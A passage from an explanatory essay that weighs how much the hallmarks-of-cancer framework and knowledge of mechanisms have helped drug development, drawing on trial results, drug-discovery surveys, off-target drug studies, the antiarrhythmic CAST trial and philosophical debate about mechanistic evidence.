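Vemurafenib blocks mutant BRAF, which about half of melanomas carry. The review *Vemurafenib* describes a trial of 675 patients whose melanoma had this mutation. Tumours shrank in 48% of patients on vemurafenib and 5% of those on chemotherapy, and six-month survival was 84% with vemurafenib and 64% with chemotherapy. The effect was short-lived, with a median time to progression of 6.9 months in longer follow-up, according to *Exploring the chemotherapeutic potential of currently used kinase inhibitors*. *Targeting the ERK Signaling Pathway in Melanoma* gives median survival as 13.6 months with vemurafenib and 10.3 with chemotherapy. Some of the chemotherapy patients later received vemurafenib, so the drug probably extended survival by more than this three-month difference.

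Trastuzumab falls between the two. It is an antibody against HER2, a growth-signal receptor that roughly a fifth of breast cancers overproduce. It was first approved in 1998 for cancer that had spread, and in 2006 for early disease (Dembic 2020, *Antitumor Drugs and Their Targets*). When given with chemotherapy to patients whose cancer had spread, it added about five months to median survival. Among women with early disease, 84% of those given trastuzumab with chemotherapy were alive after ten years, compared with 75% of those given chemotherapy alone.

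All three drugs act on the same hallmark, "self-sufficiency in growth signals", yet the benefit ranges from a few months to decades. It depends on how much a particular cancer relies on one protein and how easily it can do without it, which a doctor can't learn from the name of the hallmark. Early chronic myeloid leukaemia relies almost wholly on BCR-ABL, but imatinib usually fails within months once the leukaemia has advanced and gathered other mutations.

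The side effects also depended on the particular protein. Heart muscle needs HER2. In the first large trial, 27% of women who took trastuzumab with an older heart-damaging chemotherapy had heart problems, compared with 8% on that chemotherapy alone, which the investigators had not expected. Vemurafenib caused new skin tumours in nearly a fifth of patients. In cells with normal BRAF and active Ras, the drug strengthens the growth signal, so a treatment aimed at one hallmark of cancer produced the same hallmark elsewhere in the body.

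### Results for the other hallmarks

Venetoclax is one of the clearest successes. It blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps damaged cells alive. In 389 patients whose chronic lymphocytic leukaemia had returned, two years of venetoclax with an antibody held off progression for a median of about four and a half years, compared with 17 months for chemotherapy with the same antibody. An earlier drug, navitoclax, also blocked the related protein Bcl-xL. Platelets need Bcl-xL to survive, so patients' platelet counts fell. Chemists redesigned the molecule to spare Bcl-xL, which produced venetoclax. The improvement came from distinguishing between two proteins that belong to the same hallmark.

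Telomerase looked like an almost universal target, because most cancers switch it on. Imetelstat, which blocks it, did poorly against lung and breast tumours, probably in part because a cell stops dividing only after its telomeres have shortened over many divisions, and the tumour keeps growing in the meantime. In 2024 the FDA approved the drug for some patients with myelodysplastic syndromes, in which abnormal bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells. The approval was based on a reduced need for transfusions, not on longer survival.

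Colorectal and breast tumours both need a blood supply, so the hallmark applied equally to both, but bevacizumab had different results in the two diseases. Added to chemotherapy in a trial of 813 patients with metastatic colorectal cancer, it lengthened median survival by almost five months. In a first trial in metastatic breast cancer, it increased the time to progression from about six months to twelve, but patients did not live significantly longer. The FDA gave it a provisional approval for breast cancer in 2008 and asked for more evidence. In two further trials, the delay in progression was much smaller and there was again no gain in survival, while patients risked high blood pressure, bleeding and tears in the gut. The agency withdrew the approval in November 2011.

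#### The failure against invasion

Tumours invade tissue using matrix metalloproteinases, enzymes that cut through the material between cells. *Functional Roles of Matrix Metalloproteinases and Their Inhibitors in Melanoma* reports that companies began developing inhibitors around 1990 and that an early one, batimastat, reduced lung metastases in mice. In *A phase II trial of marimastat in advanced pancreatic cancer*, Evans, Stark and colleagues (2001) gave 113 patients marimastat, a related inhibitor.

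The larger trials failed. *Desmoplastic reaction in the microenvironment of head and neck* reports that adding marimastat to the chemotherapy drug gemcitabine lengthened median survival in pancreatic cancer by a day and a half. Among patients whose cancer had not spread beyond the pancreas, median survival was 451 days with marimastat and 266 without it. This might mean that the other patients received the drug too late, or it might be chance, as with any good result in a subgroup of a failed trial. *Novel Matrix Metalloproteinase-9 (MMP-9) Inhibitors in Cancer Treatment* mentions one better result, a significant improvement in stomach cancer, but marimastat never reached the market.

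These failures do not show that invasion is a bad target. *Matrix Metalloproteinase-9 (MMP-9) as a Therapeutic Target* reports that patients developed painful, stiff joints after one to three months, and that doctors chose doses to limit this pain without checking that the drug blocked the enzymes inside the tumour. Mice lack one of the enzymes, and nobody knew which enzymes mattered in which cancer.

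Hanahan and Weinberg's 2011 chart of drugs by hallmark (reprinted in OncLive's *What Turns a Good Cell Bad*) proposed a different way to target invasion, by blocking HGF, a protein that makes cells move, or its receptor, MET. The FDA has since approved MET inhibitors for some lung cancers, but in those cancers the altered receptor mainly drives growth, so it is unclear which hallmark explains the drugs' benefit.

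#### Genome instability and immune evasion

Olaparib works by making a tumour's DNA damage worse, although the name of the hallmark, "genome instability", might suggest looking for a drug that stabilises the genome. It stops the enzyme PARP from helping to repair DNA. Healthy cells survive because they have a second repair system that needs the *BRCA* genes, but a tumour that has lost *BRCA* lacks this system and dies. In a trial of 391 women with *BRCA*-mutated ovarian cancer that had responded to chemotherapy, 67% of those who then took olaparib were alive after seven years, compared with 47% on placebo. Older treatments also worked partly by making DNA damage worse. *Hallmarks of cancer SPECIAL!* (2026), a copy of the contents of a special issue of *Cell*, describes a review that traces attacks on genome instability from chemotherapy and radiation to PARP inhibitors.

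Checkpoint inhibitors stop T cells, which kill infected and abnormal cells, from being switched off through receptors such as CTLA-4 and PD-1. Tumours can exploit these receptors to escape attack. In 1996, the biologist James Allison's group showed that blocking CTLA-4 shrank tumours in mice. The six-hallmark list of 2000 had no entry for immune evasion, so a company guided by it would have had no reason to pursue the idea. Hanahan and Weinberg added the entry in March 2011, the same month the FDA approved ipilimumab, the first checkpoint inhibitor.

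Ipilimumab extended survival by only about four months on average, but roughly a fifth of patients with advanced melanoma were still alive many years later. Combining it with nivolumab, which blocks PD-1, worked better. In a trial of 945 patients, 43% of those on both drugs were alive after ten years, compared with 19% on ipilimumab alone. The treatment can inflame the gut, skin, liver and other organs. Researchers had reason to expect this, because mice born without CTLA-4 die within weeks from runaway T cells.

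Some entries on the 2011 list have no drug that tests them well. Vorasidenib blocks a mutant metabolic enzyme found in some brain tumours, but the enzyme's harmful product works largely by changing gene activity, so the drug could as easily go under Hanahan's later epigenetic entry. Participants in the CANTOS heart trial who took the antibody canakinumab had fewer lung cancers, so Novartis tested it in people who already had lung cancer, but those trials failed. Inflammation may help lung cancer to start but matter little once a tumour exists.

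### Why the benefits often end

In *Rethinking the war on cancer* (*The Lancet*), Hanahan (2014) wrote that scientists had developed drugs against all eight hallmarks and both enabling characteristics, but he was disappointed that "most targeted therapies are only transiently effective". The drugs he counted included telomerase inhibitors, which had not been approved at the time, and metalloproteinase inhibitors, which had already failed. His claim was slightly weaker by 2023, when *The Hallmarks of Cancer in 2023* (Anderson, 2023) reported him as saying that therapies disrupt the majority of hallmarks.

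Hanahan described two patterns of adaptive resistance. In the first, the tumour recovers the blocked capability by another route. Colorectal cancers with a BRAF mutation are a well-studied example. They have the same mutation as many melanomas, but in an early trial vemurafenib shrank the tumour in only one of 21 patients, a result that researchers explained in 2012.

1. Mutant BRAF activates a protein called MEK, which activates another called ERK, and ERK makes the cell divide.
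2. High ERK activity also holds down EGFR, a growth-signal receptor on the cell's surface.
3. Vemurafenib blocks BRAF, so ERK activity falls and EGFR is no longer held down.
4. EGFR sends a new signal through Ras and other relatives of BRAF, ERK activity returns, and the cell divides again.

Melanoma cells usually have little EGFR, so they respond to BRAF inhibitors at first. The discovery that EGFR can restore the signal these drugs block suggested combining a BRAF inhibitor with cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR. In a later trial, patients on such a combination had a median survival of about nine months, compared with six on standard treatment. The gain is small, but it came directly from that discovery.

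In the second pattern, the blocked capability stays blocked and the tumour comes to rely on another. Hanahan's example is a drug that stops new blood vessels from growing. The tumour first runs short of oxygen and may shrink. Cells that can move then have an advantage, so they invade the surrounding tissue and use the blood vessels already there. The tumour then grows again without new vessels, and may be more invasive than before. The best evidence for this sequence comes from mice. The sequence is harder to establish in patients, because a cancer that returns after treatment would often have spread anyway.

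A list of hallmarks could help most with the second pattern, since it suggests which capability a tumour might rely on next. But it leaves at least seven other capabilities to choose from, and a doctor still has to find out which one a given tumour will use. Delou, Souza and colleagues (2019), in *Highlights in Resistance Mechanism Pathways for Combination Therapy*, matched the known mechanisms of resistance to targeted drugs with hallmarks and found links to every hallmark.

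Some resistance fits neither pattern well. A leukaemia can become resistant to imatinib through a mutation in BCR-ABL that stops the drug from binding, so the same protein keeps sending the same signal. Chemists have designed newer drugs that bind the altered protein. The resistant cells may also have been present from the start, in which case the drug killed their competitors and nothing adapted. Vitiello, Amodio and Bardelli (2026), in *SnapShot*, describe this selection of resistant cells as common with targeted drugs. Hanahan mentions that some cancer cells may also stop dividing, shelter among supporting cells until treatment ends, and then start dividing again.

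### Attacking several hallmarks at once

Hanahan's remedy is to attack several hallmarks at the same time, which he calls co-targeting. In 2014 he considered targeting all ten but rejected this because the combined side effects would be too severe, and he suggested smaller combinations instead. One would block new vessels, invasion and the tumour's energy supply. Another would reduce inflammation, strengthen the T cells and damage the cancer's DNA. He also thought that giving the drugs in sequence might work better and do less harm.

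Co-targeting differs from using two drugs on one pathway. BRAF and MEK are consecutive steps in the same growth signal, so blocking both makes it harder for the tumour to restore that signal but does not act on the other hallmarks. In a trial of 704 patients with melanoma, median survival was about 26 months on a BRAF inhibitor plus a MEK inhibitor, compared with 18 months on the BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib alone. New skin tumours, a side effect of BRAF inhibitors, appeared in 1% of patients on the pair and 18% on vemurafenib, because the MEK inhibitor also blocks the signal that BRAF inhibitors set off in normal cells. Hanahan discusses this pair as a separate strategy. Its success suggests that detailed knowledge of a pathway is useful, but provides little evidence about co-targeting.

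A fair test of co-targeting has to show that two drugs together do better than their separate effects would predict. Suppose one drug shrinks tumours in 30% of patients and another in 20%, and the two act independently. Both would fail in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of patients, so the pair would shrink tumours in 44% even if neither drug made any tumour more sensitive to the other. This matters because Delou and colleagues cite a large screen of drug combinations in cultured cancer cells in which very few showed synergy, meaning a larger effect than the drugs' separate effects would explain.

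Anderson names two approved lung cancer combinations that Hanahan presented as successful examples of co-targeting. The first adds atezolizumab, a checkpoint inhibitor, to bevacizumab and chemotherapy, so it acts on both immune evasion and blood vessels. Its main trial had three groups.

| Treatment, all with chemotherapy | Median survival |
|---|---|
| Bevacizumab | 14.7 months |
| Atezolizumab | 19.0 months |
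| Both | 19.5 months |

Patients on both drugs lived significantly longer than those on bevacizumab. But patients on atezolizumab without bevacizumab did almost as well, so attacking the second hallmark seems to have added very little.

The other approved combination pairs ramucirumab, which blocks a VEGF receptor, with erlotinib, which blocks EGFR. In 449 patients whose lung cancer had an EGFR mutation, adding ramucirumab lengthened the median time to progression from 12.4 to 19.4 months. Overall survival was nearly the same in both groups.

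Ivonescimab, a newer drug, gives co-targeting better support. It is a single antibody that blocks both PD-1 and VEGF. In a trial of 398 Chinese patients with lung cancer, the median time to progression was 11.1 months with ivonescimab and 5.8 months with pembrolizumab, which blocks only PD-1. The two drugs are different antibodies, so blocking VEGF may not explain the whole difference. A longer time to progression also does not always mean a longer life, as was the case with bevacizumab in breast cancer.

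Side effects have stopped at least one promising drug combination. Vemurafenib and ipilimumab were an obvious pair to try because both help people with melanoma and they act on different hallmarks. In an early trial, four of the first six patients developed signs of serious liver damage within weeks of adding ipilimumab, and the investigators ended the study. Delou and colleagues list the usual precautions for combinations, which include choosing drugs that each work on their own and that harm different organs. The hallmarks cannot help with choosing drugs that harm different organs, because they describe tumours rather than healthy tissue.

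Giving the treatments one after the other avoids some of this harm, but the order matters. In a trial of 265 people with BRAF-mutated melanoma, one group started with two checkpoint inhibitors and the other with BRAF and MEK inhibitors, with a planned switch to the other treatment if the cancer progressed. After two years, 72% of those who started with checkpoint inhibitors were alive, compared with 52% of the other group. Both sequences targeted the same hallmarks, and only a trial could show which to target first.

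Hanahan's evidence for targeting more than one hallmark at once comes mainly from mice. In a 2023 article, he described how his group combined imipramine, an old antidepressant, with a drug that blocks VEGF signalling. Mice with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, lived longer, and established tumours shrank. AACR Meeting News reports more recent work on treating tumours caused by a papillomavirus with a combination of a vaccine, a drug against inflammatory signalling and a CTLA-4 blocker. Hanahan hopes this work will lead to clinical trials.

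He told the 2023 meeting, according to Anderson, that no co-targeting combination had yet transformed patients' long-term survival. In his 2026 review, *Hallmarks of cancer*, he still calls co-targeting a "corollary hypothesis". In *Targeting Tumour Heterogeneity through sequential timing of anti-hallmark combination therapies*, Swamy, Arakeri and colleagues (2026) propose a detailed schedule that starts with normalising the tumour's blood vessels, followed by radiotherapy, chemotherapy and then immunotherapy. They also present it as a hypothesis.

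### How many patients benefit

The trials described so far enrolled only people whose cancers suited the drug. Haslam, Kim and Prasad (2021), in *Updated estimates of eligibility for and response to genome-targeted oncology drugs*, estimated the benefit across all Americans with advanced cancer. They counted drugs that act on a genetic change found by testing the tumour. For each cancer, they used annual deaths as a stand-in for the number of people with advanced disease. They multiplied this by the share of tumours with the genetic change to estimate how many people were eligible, then by the response rate to estimate how many would respond. If 10,000 people a year died of a cancer, half had the genetic change and 60% of those responded to the drug, the method would count 5,000 eligible patients and 3,000 responders.

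| | 2006 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a genome-targeted drug | 5.13% | 13.60% |
| Expected to respond | 2.73% | 7.04% |

A response generally means the tumour shrinks by at least 30%. For the drugs available in 2020, the median response lasted 17.6 months. Haslam and colleagues note that many of these drugs had not yet been shown to lengthen life.

Haslam and colleagues chose generous assumptions, including that every patient takes a genetic test and receives the drug with the highest response rate. However, they left out patients who receive a drug for a cancer it is not approved for. In practice, many patients never have a genetic test. ASCP's *Only A Third Of Patients With Advanced Cancer Had Molecular Testing* (2025) summarises a review of about 26,000 patients, of whom 35% had comprehensive genomic profiling. Some of the others may have had a simpler test for a single gene,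 so it would be wrong to cut the 7% by two thirds.

The estimate also mostly covers one hallmark. The genetic changes that Haslam and colleagues counted are largely in growth-signal proteins, such as HER2, EGFR and BRAF. The estimate excludes bevacizumab, because no genetic test selects patients for it, and checkpoint inhibitors, which can be given to many more patients. *Updated estimates of eligibility and response* applied the same method to checkpoint inhibitors. It estimated that 1.54% of patients with advanced cancer were eligible in 2011 and 55.47% in 2023, and that the share responding rose from 0.14% to 19.60%. This estimate is also an upper bound. The widest benefit has therefore come from drugs that act on a hallmark missing from the original list.

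### The case that the list helped

The best argument for the cancer list is that it could have helped people without identifying a drug target. Researchers who study blood vessels, immune cells and DNA repair publish in different journals and use different methods. The hallmarks give them common terms for explaining why their work might matter to one another. A list could also encourage a drug company to consider what a tumour will do after the first drug succeeds, which is easy to neglect when a whole project focuses on one protein.

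The list has probably had most influence through teaching. Hanahan and Weinberg (2014) wrote the hallmarks chapter of a major oncology textbook, and stress there that the order and importance of the capabilities vary between cancers. A doctor who learned the subject this way may find it easier to understand a new drug or think of a sensible combination of drugs. This influence would barely show in the history of any single drug, so the dates in the ledger cannot rule it out.

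However, the common language is less precise than it seems. Dembic organises his review of cancer drugs around ten hallmarks, but he describes one of them as resistance to conventional therapies, including drugs. In the original list, that hallmark was ignoring the body's own signals to stop growing. Two researchers could therefore agree that a drug acts on this hallmark and mean different things.

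The idea of attacking a cancer in several ways at once is about forty years older than the version based on hallmarks. Delou and colleagues recount that in the 1960s doctors combined four drugs to treat childhood leukaemia and greatly improved remission and survival, although nobody understood at the time why the combination worked so well.

Niazi goes further and argues that many of the most promising new methods do not depend on the hallmarks. His examples include blood tests that detect fragments of tumour DNA, vaccines tailored to a patient's mutations, and drug approvals that cover any tumour with a certain genetic change, whichever organ it started in. The last example partly supports the list, which was built on the idea that cancers of different organs share mechanisms. But these approvals are based on a specific molecular change rather than a hallmark, which gives drug developers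 detail that the list leaves out.

The most direct evidence that the list helped would be project proposals or company records in which scientists chose a hallmark first and then looked for a target within it. Historians could also check whether research on immune evasion grew faster after March 2011 than it had before. That comparison would be difficult, because the survival results for ipilimumab had come out only nine months earlier and would have attracted researchers anyway.

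Co-targeting is easier to test because scientists have already tried thousands of drug pairs on cultured cancer cells. They could sort these pairs by hallmark and see whether pairs that act on two different hallmarks work together better than pairs that act on the same one, after allowing for how well each drug works alone. Cultured cells have no blood vessels or immune system, so pairs that act on hallmarks involving either would need to be compared in animals.

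## What the records of drug development say about mechanism knowledge

The histories of individual cancer drugs make a good case for knowing one protein in detail, but someone with a different view could choose different drugs as examples. Surveys of many drugs are less open to this kind of selection. They don't sort drugs by hallmark, so they can't test the lists directly, but they give some idea of which kinds of knowledge about a mechanism are associated with success, and of how often scientists who thought they had such knowledge were wrong.

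### Where new drugs begin

In target-based discovery, researchers choose a molecule, usually a protein, that they think drives a disease, and look for a compound that acts on it. In phenotypic discovery, they take a diseased cell or animal and look for a compound that improves it, whatever the compound acts on. If treatments come from knowing the mechanism, target-based discovery should have the better record.

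Between 1999 and 2008 the FDA approved 75 first-in-class drugs, which work in a way that no earlier drug did. By one count, phenotypic discovery produced 28 of them and target-based discovery only 17, even though drug companies had concentrated on targets. Among the 164 drugs that followed an existing one, target-based discovery produced 83 and phenotypic discovery 30. That makes sense because an earlier drug had already shown that the target was worth pursuing.

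The count of 28 to 17 depends heavily on definitions. It covers only small molecules, which chemists make and patients usually swallow. It leaves out 25 biologics, mostly antibodies and other proteins, which researchers generally design for a known target. The 28 also include every small molecule that did not start from a target, even those found without screening. Varenicline, for example, which helps people stop smoking, is a modified version of a plant compound whose nicotine-like activity has been known since 1912.

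A later count extended the period to 2013. The totals change with the period and with the treatment of biologics.

| First-in-class drugs counted | Target-based | Not target-based |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008, small molecules only | 17 | 28 |
| 1999–2008, biologics added as target-based | 42 | 28 |
| 1999–2013, small molecules only | 45 | 32 |
| 1999–2013, small molecules and biologics | 78 | 33 |

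Of the 33 drugs that did not start from a target, 25 came from work on a compound with known effects, as varenicline did. The other eight came from phenotypic screening in the strict sense of testing many compounds on cells or organisms without a target in mind. Phenotypic discovery therefore accounts for 37% of new kinds of drug on the first definition and 7% on the second.

Some drugs don't fit either category well. Cystic fibrosis results from faults in a single gene, *CFTR*, which makes a channel that lets chloride out of cells. The developers of ivacaftor tested compounds on cells with the faulty channel and kept those that increased chloride flow. Some reviewers call this phenotypic discovery because the test measured what the cells did. But the developers knew which protein they wanted to repair, and ivacaftor is not among the eight drugs in the strict count.

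*Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) gives the least favourable figure for targets. This review of about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years found that only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs began with a target-based assay, a laboratory test of whether a compound acts on a chosen molecule. But for most of those 150 years nobody could have run such a test, because the necessary methods for copying genes and making proteins spread only in the 1980s. The figure also leaves out target-based drugs that didn't begin with an assay. Of the 45 target-based small molecules in the 1999–2013 count, 21 came from screening, 18 from compounds already known to act on the target or a related one, and six from rational design.

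Drug discovery that starts from a target has worked best in cancer. Most of the 48 small-molecule cancer drugs approved between 1999 and 2013 began with a target, and only four came entirely from traditional phenotypic screening. Many of the targeted drugs block kinases, the family of enzymes that includes BCR-ABL and BRAF.

Knowledge of a mechanism can also come after the drug. Of the 33 drugs that did not start from a target, nine still had no clearly understood mechanism. Rapamycin and trametinib were two of the eight found by screening. Biologists learned much of what they know about mTOR by studying what rapamycin does. Researchers found trametinib, a MEK inhibitor, without choosing MEK first, but knowledge of the pathway provided the reason doctors now combine it with a BRAF inhibitor in melanoma.

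All of these counts include only successes, but finding out which kind of knowledge predicts success requires counting failures too. If companies had started 1,000 target-based projects and 100 phenotypic ones, and each approach had produced 20 drugs, the counts would show a tie even though the phenotypic projects had succeeded ten times as often.

### Programmes with genetic support

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) studied one kind of mechanism knowledge, genetic links between drug targets and diseases. They took 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database of drug development, including pairings that companies had abandoned. They checked whether geneticists had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. About 7% of the pairings had this genetic support.

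Their measure, relative success, is the success rate of supported programmes divided by the success rate of the rest:

relative success = (supported successes ÷ supported programmes) ÷ (unsupported successes ÷ unsupported programmes)

| Invented example | Entered human trials | Approved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With genetic support | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Without genetic support | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

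In this example, the relative success is 26% ÷ 10% = 2.6, which is also what Minikel and colleagues found for progress from first human trial to market. Even with this ratio, nearly three quarters of the supported programmes fail, and 100 of the 126 approved drugs have no genetic support.

Genetic evidence has this predictive value because an inherited variant works much like an experiment on one target. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits, much as it determines who gets the drug in a randomised trial. The child has the variant from conception, so the disease cannot have caused it. If people with a less active version of a gene get less heart disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein has a reasonable chance of preventing it too.

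The standard example is PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL cholesterol from the blood. Some families with an overactive form have very high cholesterol and early heart disease. In an American study, Black participants with one disabled copy of the gene had 28% less LDL cholesterol than those without one, and 88% less coronary heart disease over 15 years. Companies developed antibodies that block the protein. In a large trial, one of them lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% but reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by only 15% over about two years. The effect was in the direction the genetics suggested but smaller, probably because the trial participants had already had decades of higher cholesterol.

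Several details in the survey suggest that the genes are informative about causes. Genetic support made the most difference in the second and third phases of human trials, when researchers find out whether a drug works, and the least in the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Minikel and colleagues also found that when companies had tried a drug against several diseases, the odds of reaching a later stage were 82% higher for the diseases with genetic support. This comparison helps rule out drug quality as the explanation, because a well-made drug should do better in all of its diseases, with or without genetic support.

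Relative success was also higher when a disease was more firmly linked to a particular gene. It was 3.7 for rare inherited disorders, for which geneticists have usually identified the faulty gene. For common diseases, they compare the DNA of many thousands of people and often find only a region that contains several genes. Relative success rose with confidence that they had picked the right gene from the region. The size of a variant's effect made no clear difference. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol substantially, although common variants near the gene for the enzyme they block have only a small effect on it.

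The result doesn't prove that choosing targets by their genetics would raise the success rate by the same factor. In most cases the genetic link was found only after the drug programme had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review written before the 2024 survey, describes the benefit of choosing targets this way as still unclear. This timing has one advantage, since a company could not have pushed a programme harder because of evidence it didn't yet have. The general finding has also held up over time. A 2015 study that shares an author with the 2024 survey had estimated that genetic support doubles the success rate, and King, Davis and Degner (2019) re-examined that estimate in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* and found similar results.

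Genetic evidence is also much more useful for ranking drugs already in trials than for finding new ones. Minikel and colleagues examined 862 genes that large surveys of DNA had linked to type 2 diabetes. One of the 217 genes known before 2020 had become the target of an approved diabetes drug without other genetic evidence, as had two of the 645 found since. Among 19 genes that cause rare inherited forms of diabetes or related syndromes, four are targets of approved drugs, a far higher yield. A long list of genes with real statistical links to a disease can therefore contain very few useful targets.

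### Drugs that kill cells without their supposed target

Even with good evidence about a target, developers may be wrong about whether their drug acts on it. Jason Sheltzer's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, found this problem by accident while looking for genes that deadly tumours need. Sheltzer told Wang in an interview for the US National Cancer Institute that the laboratory had included the protein MELK as a control it was sure would work. MELK is very active in aggressive cancers, earlier experiments had suggested that tumours depend on it, and doctors were already testing a MELK inhibitor in patients.

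In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (2017), Lin, Giuliano and colleagues used CRISPR, a technique for cutting a chosen gene, to stop cancer cells from making working MELK. The cells multiplied as fast as before, so the high level of MELK in aggressive tumours was a correlate of their growth rather than a cause. The MELK inhibitor still worked on cells without MELK, so it must have been acting on something else.

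The group then tested ten drugs aimed at six proteins (Lin, Giuliano and colleagues, 2019, *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*). According to the review *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?*, cancers were supposed to depend on five of the proteins: HDAC6, p38α, PAK4, PBK and PIM1. The sixth, caspase-3, helps cells to destroy themselves. Cancer cells lacking any one of the six grew normally, and every drug killed cells just as well when its supposed target was missing.

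Earlier researchers had mostly relied on chemical inhibitors and on RNA interference, which reduces the amount of a protein. Both can also affect proteins other than the intended one. If an inhibitor kills cells by an unknown route, an experiment with it will seem to confirm that the cells need its official target. There may also be social reasons for such mistakes. *Measuring drug target success*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that developers lose credibility if they propose a drug without a mechanism.

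Lin and colleagues found the real target of one of the ten drugs, OTS964, which its developers had designed to block PBK. They exposed cancer cells to the drug until a few resistant ones grew, then looked for mutations that the survivors shared. They found one in another enzyme, CDK11, and putting it into fresh cells made those cells resistant too. The same kind of evidence supports BCR-ABL as the target of imatinib, since mutations in BCR-ABL can make leukaemias resistant to the drug.

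OTS964 then became useful in a way its developers had not intended. Blazek (2023), in *Therapeutic potential of CDK11 in cancer*, discusses work showing that the drug interrupts RNA splicing, the editing step between a gene and its protein. That finding had revealed what CDK11 mainly does. In 2026, *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney* reported that OTS964 prolonged the lives of mice with a rare childhood kidney cancer. The drug may yet become a treatment, but a doctor who chose patients for their high PBK levels would have chosen the wrong ones.

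The ten drugs were not a random sample, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of cancer drugs have the wrong target. Removing a gene from cells in a dish is also an imperfect test of whether a target is worthwhile. *Cellular Fitness Phenotypes of Cancer Target Genes from Oncobiology to Cancer Therapeutics* reports that cancer cells often grew normally without the targets of approved drugs, including HER2, CDK4 and CDK6. Some tumours don't rely on those proteins, and one protein may compensate for the loss of another. A drug such as bevacizumab acts on blood vessels, which are absent from a dish of cells. These objections apply to the question of whether a target is worthwhile, but not to the question of whether a drug works through its target, because a drug that kills cells lacking its target cannot be killing them through that target.

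### A target reached and the patients harmed

In the opposite error, a drug hits its intended target but patients do worse. The best-known case comes from cardiology. Many heart attack survivors have extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Sudden death usually happens when the rhythm of those chambers breaks down completely. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats because it seemed reasonable that this would prevent some of these deaths.

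The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Its investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide after patients had been in this stage for an average of ten months, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). By then, 56 of the 730 patients on these two drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the treatment was meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as common on the drugs. In the final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs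 had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about five extra deaths for every 100 people treated.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the investigators continued to test moricizine in a second trial but ended that early too, because too many patients died of heart problems in the first two weeks and a later benefit was unlikely.

In several failed trials of aging drugs, the drug may not have reached its target. This trial's design rules out that explanation, because everyone in the randomised stage had shown that a drug could suppress their extra beats. Either the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, or they contributed to sudden death but the drugs did greater harm in some other way. Many cardiologists suspect that the drugs slowed electrical signals in damaged muscle and so made fatal rhythms more likely. In 1991 the investigators wrote that the mechanism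 was unknown. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and heart failure, were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, so a doctor watching individual patients would have had little warning.

### Whether a mechanism counts as evidence

Cases like this one have led some doctors to distrust arguments from mechanisms altogether. Evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks types of evidence by reliability, puts randomised trials and summaries of them near the top. It usually puts reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom or leaves it out.

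Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, objected to this, arguing that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both a correlation that other factors don't explain and a mechanism that could produce it. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives mobile phones as an example. Two large studies found more of certain cancers among the heaviest users, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism weak. It considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not treat phones as an established cause.

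The philosopher Jeremy Howick thinks it is too strict to require a known mechanism before accepting a treatment. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011), he points out that doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still don't fully understand general anaesthesia. Patients can also die while doctors wait for a mechanism. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that hand disinfection prevented fatal infections after childbirth, but other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain them.

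Of Howick's examples, hormone replacement therapy is the most awkward for Russo and Williamson, because the two kinds of evidence agreed. Women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease, and biologists could explain why, since estrogen appeared to improve blood fats, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting. Then a large randomised trial found more heart disease and strokes among women on the treatment. In the earlier comparisons, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones could not have prevented murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Some researchers still think the treatment protects women who start in their fifties.

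Williamson can fairly answer that his thesis requires a correlation that other factors don't explain, which the early studies had not established. He also says that researchers need only show that some mechanism exists, without knowing its details, and that a good trial can itself be evidence of this. Howick replies that the thesis then requires very little beyond the trial. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, concludes that the thesis is ambiguous and that two weaker versions are worth defending, but not the stronger ones.

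Neither side thinks that a plausible mechanism would have justified giving antiarrhythmic drugs to heart attack survivors without a trial. They disagree about whether a very good trial is enough without a mechanism. The point they agree on matters more to someone deciding how far to trust a list of mechanisms.

Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence when it is good enough. He defines it as a chain of inferences from the treatment to something patients care about, such as living longer. In the argument for antiarrhythmic drugs, the inference from the drug to fewer extra beats was well tested, but the inference from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths was weak. Later work by Howick, Aronson and Paul Glasziou gives further reasons for caution, including that mechanisms can behave paradoxically and that knowledge from a tightly controlled laboratory may not apply elsewhere. They also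 describe a circular problem that affects all animal research. To know that a mechanism works the same way in people as in mice, researchers must already know a good deal about how it works in people.

### From a process to a target

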